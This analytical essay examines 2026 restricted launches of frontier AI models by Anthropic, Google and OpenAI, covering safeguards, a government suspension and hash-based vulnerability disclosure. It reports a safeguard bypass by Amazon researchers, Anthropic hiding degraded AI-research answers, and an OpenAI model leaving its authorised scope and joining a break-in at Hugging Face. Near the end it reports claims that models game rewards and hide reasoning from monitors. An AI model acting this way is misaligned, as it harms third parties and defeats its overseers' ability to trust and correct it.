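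Anthropic met its condition as worded in April, since it made progress on safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs. The published evidence falls somewhat short of the June wording. The safeguards would probably stop nearly everyone who tried casually to get dangerous outputs and delay experts by an unknown amount.

The safeguards on biology suggest that Anthropic was not simply looking for permission to launch. In the April System Card, it had judged, while very uncertain, that the risk from new biological or chemical weapons would remain low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. By June it was no longer sure that its existing, narrow block on bioweapons questions was enough, so it made Fable 5 pass most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Many scientists were therefore paying twice the price of Opus 4.8 for a model that often passed their questions to Opus 4.8.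 Anthropic would have had little reason to add this restriction if it had wanted only to sell the model.

### Protection against copying

Fable 5's third set of classifiers looks for *distillation*, which means training another model on a stronger model's answers. A competitor that trains on the answers to a few million questions can get some of the benefit of Anthropic's research. Anthropic said it had already caught large-scale attempts to distill Claude into models in authoritarian countries, and argued that these models could reach the public without proper safeguards.

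A rival that copied Fable 5's ordinary programming could end up with a better hacking model, even if the classifiers for hacking and biology left it only harmless answers to train on. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general ability at coding and reasoning, and AISI has likewise found that hacking skill often emerges as a by-product of improvements in those abilities, according to The Decoder. The classifier that guards against copying also protects Anthropic's revenue, and nothing in its published description would let an outsider tell how much each reason counted.

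Fear of copying could also help explain the April restriction, since nobody can distil a model they can't use. But the Glasswing partners included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all develop their own AI models. Anthropic probably trusted them more than an anonymous customer to respect the terms, and Google and Amazon had invested in the company. Even so, if Anthropic's main fear had been losing its secrets to competitors, it probably would not have chosen these partners.

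Anthropic's treatment of AI research is harder to defend. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 also gave worse answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. In its launch post, Anthropic described the fallback for hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation, and promised to tell users whenever it occurred. The post did not mention the limit on AI research, and Anthropic at first hid it from affected users. After criticism, the company apologised and changed its approach.

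There is a safety argument for such a limit. Anthropic had worried since at least 2022 about speeding up the development of AI, and a model that helps other companies build stronger models could do that. But in its April announcement, Anthropic gave hacking as the reason for withholding Mythos Preview, and the release condition was mostly about hacking too. Anthropic's competitors would be among those most affected by a limit on AI research, while Anthropic could go on using its own models for the same work.

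Hiding the limit made it worse, because a researcher who unknowingly gets a degraded answer, perhaps while doing safety research, may waste weeks on it or publish a wrong result. A biologist whose question goes to Opus 4.8 knows that the answer comes from a weaker model and can look elsewhere. Anthropic might have hidden the limit to make it harder to evade, but it announced its classifiers for hacking, where evasion would be more dangerous. The limit looks more like a way to protect Anthropic's lead than the other safeguards do, though it may well have served safety too.

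### The government suspends both models

Three days after the launch, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

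Fortune (2026) reported that the government feared people could get around the safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding narrow and said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. It argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new models.

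Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. This comparison needs the same caution as AISLE's similar test in April. A weak model may find a flaw easily once somebody has shown it where to look, and Anthropic did not say how much code it had given each model to search. The claim about the exploit is stronger, because building an exploit starts from a known flaw. Anthropic was also making a narrower claim than it had in April. It still held that Mythos 5 was uniquely dangerous without safeguards, and argued only that Amazon's technique had not unlocked the dangerous capabilities.

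On 26 June the government let a small group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic said that government researchers who tested both the old and new safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

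The new classifier doesn't explain the government's change of mind well. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, blocking it barely reduced the danger. The government had been alarmed that someone got past the safeguards within days of the launch, and blocking one technique didn't settle how many others people would find. Officials may have learned during those two weeks that the safeguards were better than they had feared, but they published no test results to show it.

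## Software flaws kept secret until they are patched

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it also withheld the details of thousands of flaws that the model had found in other people's software. Such details are dangerous because they show attackers how to break in, but they become nearly harmless once everyone has installed a fix. Security researchers have long had rules for handling them that set in advance when the secrecy will end. Most of the developers in the earlier cases never set such an end point.

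### How coordinated disclosure works

The usual arrangement is *coordinated disclosure*, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes later. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, keeps an up-to-date account of its own version:

1. The team sends the maker a private technical report with a 90-day deadline.
2. Within about a week, it announces that it has reported a flaw. It names the maker, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details.
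3. The maker writes a fix, called a patch, and offers it to users. If the patch is nearly ready at the deadline, the team may allow up to 14 more days.
4. The team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, which gives users time to install it. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway.

For a flaw reported on 1 March, the deadline is 30 May. If the maker releases a patch on 20 April, the details come out on 20 May. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days.

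The team publishes unpatched flaws after a deadline because its researchers had let makers set the timetable for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. Attackers often find the same flaws independently, so users were not safe in the meantime. Deadlines seem to have worked. Of the 1,927 flaws the team handled between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 more within the extension. The team published only 60, about 3%, without a patch.

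Willis (2025) introduced the early announcement in step 2 as an experiment for Project Zero, mainly to speed up fixes that must pass from one company to another before they reach users. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) expressed "mixed feelings" about it. In Bostrom's terms, the announcement spreads an idea without the data. Project Zero argues that this barely helps attackers, since all complex software has flaws. That argument will weaken if attackers can cheaply set an AI model to search whatever product the team names. But the announcement also lets outsiders see when the 90 days began and whether the team kept to them.

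### Anthropic's hash commitments

Anthropic had a similar policy in place a month before it announced Mythos Preview. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) sets a 90-day deadline. Under the policy, Anthropic will generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. It also aims to share details after 90 days or when a patch is released, whichever comes first. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, called these provisions contradictory. They may refer to different amounts of detail, but the policy does not make this clear. It also lets Anthropic adjust deadlines in "extenuating circumstances".

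In April, more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore described several of them without naming the software, and acknowledged that this made its claims hard to verify. It included hashes so that readers could check some of the claims later.

A hash is a short string of characters that a public formula calculates from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, any change to the file gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash. Suppose a researcher writes "ExampleMail's login page accepts a blank password", whose hash is 7c1e90. On 1 May she publishes only the hash. In August, after a patch, she publishes the sentence. Anyone can then put the sentence through the formula, get 7c1e90 and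 conclude that she had written exactly those words by 1 May. If she had changed "blank" to "short" in July, the hashes would not match.

These hashes are invented and much too short for real use, and an attacker could guess such a simple sentence by hashing many likely ones. Carlini and colleagues used 56-character hashes of whole reports and of programs that demonstrate a flaw. They listed 15 hashes and promised to replace each with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Their post still showed all 15 on 17 July, which was probably within the limit because the work it described was from only the month before the post. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic has revealed the documents since.

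Anthropic has followed the same procedure on a larger scale with a public dashboard, whose ledger held 7,349 hashes by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). When the disclosure period for a flaw ends, Anthropic names the software and normally publishes the document behind the hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to download that document, calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

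Anthropic published hashes and later revealed reports, but there is no clear independent confirmation that the reports match the hashes. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, examined the ledger twice. He compared totals, dates and severity ratings, but did not report recalculating the hashes.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A hash proves that a file existed by the time somebody outside the company could see the hash. The "date committed" in Anthropic's ledger is weaker evidence, because it comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated or posted the hash. Anyone relying on the dates needs an independently saved copy of the ledger.

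Matching hashes can also mislead if the author reveals only the successes. Somebody could commit to 100 reports, publish the five that turned out well and never reveal the rest. Anthropic guards against this by leaving every hash on the ledger, even after withdrawing the finding. A later review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), counted 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones. Some withdrawn findings duplicated known flaws and others got a new hash after an edit, so not every withdrawal meant a mistake. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash and its date, and can't tell why it was withdrawn.

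A hash also doesn't show that the contents are true or important. Carlini and colleagues noted that the files behind their hashes could be empty. An exaggerated report would match its hash just as an accurate one would, because a match only shows that nobody has altered the report.

Among the published findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers (the people who look after its code) rated for severity, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. The security firms that Anthropic engaged to review findings were closer to Claude, giving the same rating in 88% of 1,868 cases. But of the 302 flaws that Claude called critical, the firms agreed about only 170, or 56%. Maintainers usually know best how people use their software, though they may also be reluctant to call their own mistakes critical.

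### How many flaws have been fixed

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a May post to a public security mailing list, reproduces the dashboard's first totals, so there is a record of them that Anthropic does not control. The table compares them with November's totals. The May figure for candidates comes from Garrity's first review.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
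|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The candidates are possible flaws that Claude reported, before anyone checked them. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 (94%) as real. The confirmed flaws include some that somebody had already reported and some that maintainers don't intend to fix. Another 3,225 findings went to maintainers without the firms' review, and Anthropic warns that these may include false alarms.

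At the time of Garrity's second review, the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, more than twice as many as he could find in the ledger. The 45-day wait after each patch may explain part of the difference. Anthropic has since stopped counting many reports that turned out to be duplicates, so the comparison between May and November is approximate.

Even so, reports have outpaced repairs. Between the two dates, the totals grew by about 21 reports and 3 patches a day. At that rate, patching the 4,458 reported flaws that still lack a patch would take almost four years, though maintainers will reject some of those reports. Anthropic (2026) attributed the delay to the limited number of people available to check findings, report them, and write and distribute patches.

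These delays make the 90-day deadline hard to keep. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, and by November all of those reports were more than 160 days old. It knew of only 629 patches for reports of any age, so at least 967 of the early flaws were still unpatched after the deadline, or somewhat fewer after removing duplicates. Under the policy, Anthropic should publish those flaws unless it has granted an exception. The dashboard's headline totals don't show how many it has published without a patch. In June, Garrity had already found ten that were past the deadline and still unpublished.

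Project Zero can defend publishing unpatched flaws because it rarely has to do so, and because turning one of its reports into a working attack takes a lot of skilled work. Anthropic, by contrast, would be publishing hundreds, and AI models can now do much of that work. But keeping the flaws secret indefinitely is also dangerous, because criminals may be finding them too. Garrity found 18 revealed flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people are finding the same ones.

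### The danger after a patch appears

Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, by comparing the old and new versions of the program. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude models could do this with security updates for Firefox and Windows. The most capable model succeeded in many cases, and took hours to do work that has often taken experts weeks. This was Anthropic's own laboratory test, and an attacker would still have to find vulnerable targets and avoid detection. But it suggests that the time between a patch's release and its installation has become more dangerous.

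An invented example shows how the peak of danger can move. A flaw affects a million machines, and two criminal groups know about it. A rough measure of the danger is the number of groups times the number of exposed machines, or 2 million. The maker then releases a patch, and 50 more groups start studying it. If they need a month and only 50,000 machines are still unpatched by then, the danger is 52 × 50,000, or 2.6 million. If AI lets them finish in a day, while 900,000 machines are still exposed, the danger is 46.8 million.

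As Willis wrote before Mythos existed, a flaw isn't fixed for users until they install the patch. Some hospital equipment and industrial machinery goes months without updates, so the same flaw can be harmless on one network and dangerous on another.

This also weakens the case for withholding details after a patch. Project Zero already believed that attackers quickly work out a flaw from its patch, while defenders seldom have the resources for the same analysis. If AI makes that analysis easy for attackers, withholding details for 30 or 45 days hides less from them and may deprive defenders of information they could use. Faster updates would do more good. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, now releases small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly.

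### Why a model has no comparable end date

Despite these complications, publishing a flaw's details after a patch supports the original reason for secrecy. Somebody who says "this is dangerous until users have a fix" implies that they will publish once users have one, and an honest person would then do so. Suppose 100 people who claim to hold a secret flaw are honest and 100 are bluffing. If 90 of the honest people and 5 of the bluffers later reveal a report that matches its hash and describes a flaw the maker has fixed, then about 95% of those who pass this test were honest. By contrast, an AI developer that releases a withheld model when nothing relevant has changed looks less sincere.

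The deadline also gives outsiders a way to interpret silence. If a hash remains unexplained long after its date, they have reason to suspect that the report was wrong or that its author has broken the promise. When a developer gives no date, no one can say it is late, however long it waits.

But patching a flaw doesn't remove a model's general ability to find others. OpenBSD's developers could correct the 27-year-old error that Mythos Preview found, and knowing about it would then be of little help in attacking an updated machine. The model could still look for errors in other programs, including ones that nobody has written yet. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had objected to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 on similar grounds.

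Better software could eventually make the ability less dangerous. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, and some programming languages prevent whole classes of error. But nobody can say when enough software will be secure, so a developer has to base its release decision on something else, such as whether a safeguard passes a stated test.

The restriction was meant to give defenders time, so Anthropic could have made the release of a Mythos-class model depend on patching. Instead, it made the release depend on safeguards, and launched Fable 5 eighteen days after the dashboard recorded 97 patches. If it had waited for maintainers to fix 90% of the flaws it had reported, it would still have been waiting in November, and every new flaw the model found would have delayed the release further.

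## GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon: restricted launches in autumn 2026

Anthropic took two months to follow Mythos Preview with a public model of the same class. Its two main rivals moved faster in autumn 2026. Google kept Gemini 4 Argon from the public for 13 days. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days after giving it the company's highest danger rating for hacking, but blocked its most advanced hacking functions. OpenAI also reportedly shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision that is much harder to explain as a sales tactic.

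### Google's condition for releasing Argon

Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a model for programming, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". AFP quoted Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, as saying that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google would at first give the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to keep it from hackers.

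These experts belonged to the Fairwind Program, an early-access scheme that Google had announced four weeks earlier, according to Security Arsenal's *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Launch Cyber AI Models* (2026). The programme has more than 650 partners, which may give access only to their own security staff, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*.

The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google said it would gather feedback from early testers and "iterate on guardrails" before opening the model to developers, businesses and consumers "as soon as possible". Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* lists four areas in which Google said it had to strengthen its safeguards: misuse, prompt injection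 (hidden instructions in material the model reads), monitoring for misbehaviour by the model, and the sealed environments in which it runs.

This was a weak release condition. As with Imagen in 2022, Google did not say how well the safeguards had to work. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reported a firmer condition, that Google would release the model only after finishing its tests with government agencies and trusted partners. But in the words The Indian Express quotes, Google committed only to taking part in the government's process while it expanded access. It is unclear whether officials had finished by 13 October.

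Google had already made its commercial plans. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reported introductory API prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, which would later double. Paid API customers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan would get access first. A company that expected to spend months on safeguards would have little reason to publish introductory prices, so Google probably planned on a short wait from the start. This suggests that the restriction was a scheduled stage of the launch, though it doesn't mean Google invented the danger.

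On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced in the headline of a second post that Argon was "now available for everyone". In practice, access was limited to paying customers. *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that Google was giving the model to subscribers on two of its plans and to developers on the paid tier of its API.

### What Google published about its safeguards

On the day of the wider release, Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's approach to Argon's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, has sections on outside testing of the model's hacking abilities and on how well its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them.

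thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a blogger's review of the 217-page report, quotes the main finding. Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the company's first critical level for hacking, at which a model might give substantial help to people planning high-impact cyberattacks. Google reached a similar conclusion about biological information. So the formal hazard claim had two hedges in it: Google was not sure that Argon was near the level, and did not claim that it had reached it.

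The table sets the four areas from September beside what Google reported in October, as thezvi describes it.

| Area Google said it would strengthen | What it reported in October |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Results from attempts to provoke bad behaviour "satisfied required launch thresholds" |
| Prompt injection | Argon resisted attacks "in most test scenarios" |
| Monitoring the model | Automated monitors check its reasoning and actions and can call in a response team |
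| Sealed environments | Google scans and hardens the environments in which it trains models |

The table does not show what Google improved between 30 September and 13 October, and it is unclear whether Google changed any safeguard in that time. The comparisons thezvi discusses are with older Gemini models, and he complains that Google switched between two of them so that Argon always came out ahead. To show that the restricted phase helped, Google would have to give before-and-after figures for the same safeguard. For example, if attackers had got past it in 40 of 1,000 attempts at the start and 5 of 1,000 at the end, outsiders could see how much it had improved over the 13 days.

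The blogger also complained that Google kept its descriptions of the safeguards vague to protect trade secrets, and gave many scores without enough context to interpret them. Another concern was that Argon was much more likely than earlier models to detect that it was being tested. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would for a customer, so good results are harder to trust.

The early testers were also poorly placed to help with one of the four areas, cybersecurity. According to Hindustan Times, Google said it would give trusted defenders a version of Argon without its cyber guardrails. People using that version can learn how good the model is at hacking, but not whether the guardrails would stop a criminal. Google may have had other testers check the guardrails.

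Thirteen days was also a short head start for defenders, compared with the 90 that Google's Project Zero team gives software makers to fix a flaw. The lasting protection came from the guardrails on the public version, which the restricted version lacked.

Argon scored 68% on a test of repairing vulnerabilities, level with GPT-6 Astra and a point above Claude Opus 5.5, according to the same newspaper. Google also said that early testers had used Argon to find a flaw in hospital software that other advanced models had missed. The first result suggests that Argon adds little risk beyond that of other models, and the second suggests that it adds more, but neither measures how well Argon can attack a system. After reading the safety report, thezvi saw nothing in Argon to raise "the big red flags and alarms".

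Google DeepMind (2025) described an earlier, more demanding version of Google's safety policy. If a model reached a critical level for misuse, the company would prepare safeguards and write a *safety case*, an argument for the model's safety that others could assess. Under such a rule, it matters greatly whether a model has reached the level or might only be approaching it, and Google's wording left that open. thezvi thought that the three major developers had made reasonable decisions so far, but that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

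### OpenAI's rising estimate of the danger from Astra

OpenAI's warning about Astra got stronger as the release approached. In the other cases, the developer usually gave a warning, waited, and then explained why release had become acceptable.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Reuters reported at the time that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach that level. According to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), the rating required OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

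Two days later OpenAI began the rollout with a limited set of organisations. In its launch post, it promised access "over the coming days" to paying ChatGPT users and API developers. The public version refused advanced hacking requests, according to Free Press Journal. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to widen access, with less restrictive safeguards, through a programme called Daybreak.

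OpenAI mainly restricted what Astra would do, while Google delayed public access to all of Argon. OpenAI's approach is better for most customers, since an accountant, for example, doesn't need a model to break into networks. But it also relies more on safeguards, as Anthropic's release of Fable 5 did. A short delay would help only if OpenAI used it to find weaknesses it would otherwise have missed.

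The rising estimate is mild evidence that OpenAI meant it. A company that wanted only to launch on time could have stopped at "cannot rule out" and avoided the stricter rules that came with a Critical rating. But that rating also marks the model as extremely capable, and OpenAI was advertising Astra to customers as the state of the art in cybersecurity. The blocked functions are better evidence because every day they cost OpenAI sales to security firms it had not yet approved.

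OpenAI also had officials to satisfy. At a meeting of G20 ministers in early September, Altman called the government's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process", according to Axios. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had ordered the restrictions on Fable 5 in June, was interviewing him on stage, so Altman had a strong reason to speak well of the review.

### OpenAI's criticism of Mythos and its own restrictions

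In April, Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos Preview. Five months later, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest risk rating and let only people it had chosen use the model's full hacking abilities.

OpenAI had set out its approach that spring in its plan for cybersecurity. It wanted "broad access" so that more people could benefit, and called its policy "controlled acceleration", which meant getting advanced abilities to trusted defenders quickly while keeping safeguards, monitoring and the power to intervene. The defenders it listed included government agencies, banks, software companies, and state and local governments. By this account, OpenAI differed from Anthropic in how many people it would serve and how fast, but both companies accepted that some users should get more access than others.

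The difference was real in April, when Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview only to about 50 organisations. It had mostly disappeared by September, when OpenAI began selling Astra much as Anthropic had been selling Fable 5 since June.

The charge of hypocrisy against Altman is weaker than it looks. He can still say that he objected to Anthropic's tone and never to the precautions. Models also improved between April and September, so a restriction that seemed excessive for one could be sensible for the next. But OpenAI's own launch included a warning about hacking and a list of approved users. This weakens the suggestion that a developer who talks like this must be selling something, since the same would then be true of OpenAI.

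### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' summary of the story, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI had blocked Astra's hacking functions because of what customers might do with them, but with GPT-6.1 Astra it was worried about what the model might do by itself while carrying out an innocent request. A classifier that screens customers' requests does little to prevent that, since there is nothing wrong with the request.

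Dropping a planned release is expensive. OpenAI gave up whatever the model would have earned that autumn, and left October to Google, which opened Argon to the public on the 13th. It also did without the publicity of announcing a dangerous new model, because the news came from a newspaper. (Companies do sometimes leak on purpose, but this would have been an odd story to leak, since it made OpenAI's training look unreliable.)

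Shelving the model was less of a sacrifice for two reasons, and a company with no interest in safety might have done the same. First, OpenAI still had something new to sell. Digital Trends described its GPT-6.1 Sol in another headline as "surprisingly close to Astra at a fraction of the cost". Second, an agent that ignores its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. A business won't pay for software that might enter a supplier's computers without permission, and OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face in July.

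An example with invented numbers shows how much the second point matters. Suppose a sincere developer would shelve a model with these test results half the time. If one that only pretends to care would do so 10% of the time, shelving the model should raise an outsider's confidence that the developer is sincere from 50% to 83%. If fear of angry customers made the pretender shelve it 30% of the time, that confidence should rise only to 63%.

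When OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, nobody outside the company could know whether a bad test result would have stopped the release. A year later, a bad result apparently did stop a release, which makes OpenAI's other decisions to go ahead somewhat more credible. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's warnings of misuse, which concern a different danger and need different tests.

### What unnamed employees can establish

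In November, Mills reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

The sources gave technical reasons. As models trained by reinforcement learning improve, they get better at cheating to earn their rewards, including by bypassing safety measures. Researchers had also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the sources said the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the monitors. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

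Mills had more than two dozen sources but named none of them. That is enough to show that some people in and around the two companies are seriously alarmed, but not how common the alarm is. If the companies had 10,000 employees between them and only 1% felt this way, that would be 100 people, about four times the number of sources. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, and some of the sources were outside the companies.

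Sources have a good reason to stay anonymous, since people who say their employer's best product is unsafe may lose their jobs. But readers then can't check what a source had seen, or whether several sources were repeating the same rumour. The claim about hidden reasoning most needs checking, because an outsider could confirm it only by testing the internal models.

On-the-record statements support other parts of the story. OpenAI has acknowledged that an unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face attack. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making models behave as their developers intend) posted a line from an essay by Amodei, who wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Amodei said much the same when Anthropic listed its shares. Giving this warning to new shareholders is riskier than giving it on a friendly podcast, though it also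 implies that the technology is powerful. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

The story's headline went further than its text, calling the models "too powerful to ever release" even though some of the insiders thought the problem was fixable. Newspapers similarly exaggerated OpenAI's position on GPT-2 in 2019, turning "not sure" into "too dangerous". If one of these models goes on sale next year, critics will probably quote the headline against the companies, although neither company made that claim.

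It is also unclear whether keeping a model in-house hurts a company commercially. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to produce mathematical proofs, and could use them to build better products while competitors had no access. Some people suggested to Mills that the companies keep their most advanced models and let outsiders benefit through more limited products in science, mathematics and business. That might be safer than a general release, but it would also leave the companies with an advantage that nobody else could buy. Halting the *training* of new models would be a much stronger signal, because the companies would lose the internal benefits as well.

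### Restriction as a routine launch step

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos in April was news around the world. By early September, according to Security Arsenal, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had set up programmes that gave defenders controlled access to models for security work. When Google restricted Argon later that month, Droid Life's *Gemini 4 Argon is Here But Not For You* (2026) began by saying the news did not need much time, and compared the restriction to those on other companies' recent models.

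The US government encouraged the change. Rozen and Godoy reported in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that the Trump administration had extended its testing of unreleased models to those three companies. R&D World described an order in which the government asks developers for up to 30 days' access to a model before they release it to "other trusted partners". The process is voluntary, but the wording implies that trusted partners will get the model before the public does.

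A developer may restrict a model because officials expect it to do so. The Indian Express thought that Google was keen to avoid a standoff like Anthropic's. Avoiding a standoff is a sensible reason for a short wait, but outsiders cannot learn from it whether Google itself was worried about Argon.

Another invented example shows how outsiders learn less from a restriction when developers restrict models routinely. Of 100 new models, 20 would be seriously dangerous without safeguards. While restriction is unusual, developers restrict 16 of the dangerous models and 8 of the other 80, so a restricted model has a 67% chance of being dangerous. Once restriction is routine, they restrict 19 of the dangerous models and 72 of the others, so the chance falls to 21%, almost the same as the 20% for a model picked at random.

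Routine restricted launches may still be worthwhile. Testers can find problems during the restricted phase whether or not anyone suspected them, and a company that always starts with one doesn't have to alarm its customers by calling a particular model dangerous. The routine also weakens the suspicion that developers withhold models for publicity, because a practice that competitors share attracts little press coverage.

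Because developers now usually withhold a new model for a few weeks, one that is unusually worried needs some other way to show it. It could withhold the model for much longer, publish a test that the model has to pass, or cancel the release, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Google did none of these with Argon. It withheld the model for 13 days, as one would expect from a company following the new custom, whatever its staff believed about the danger.
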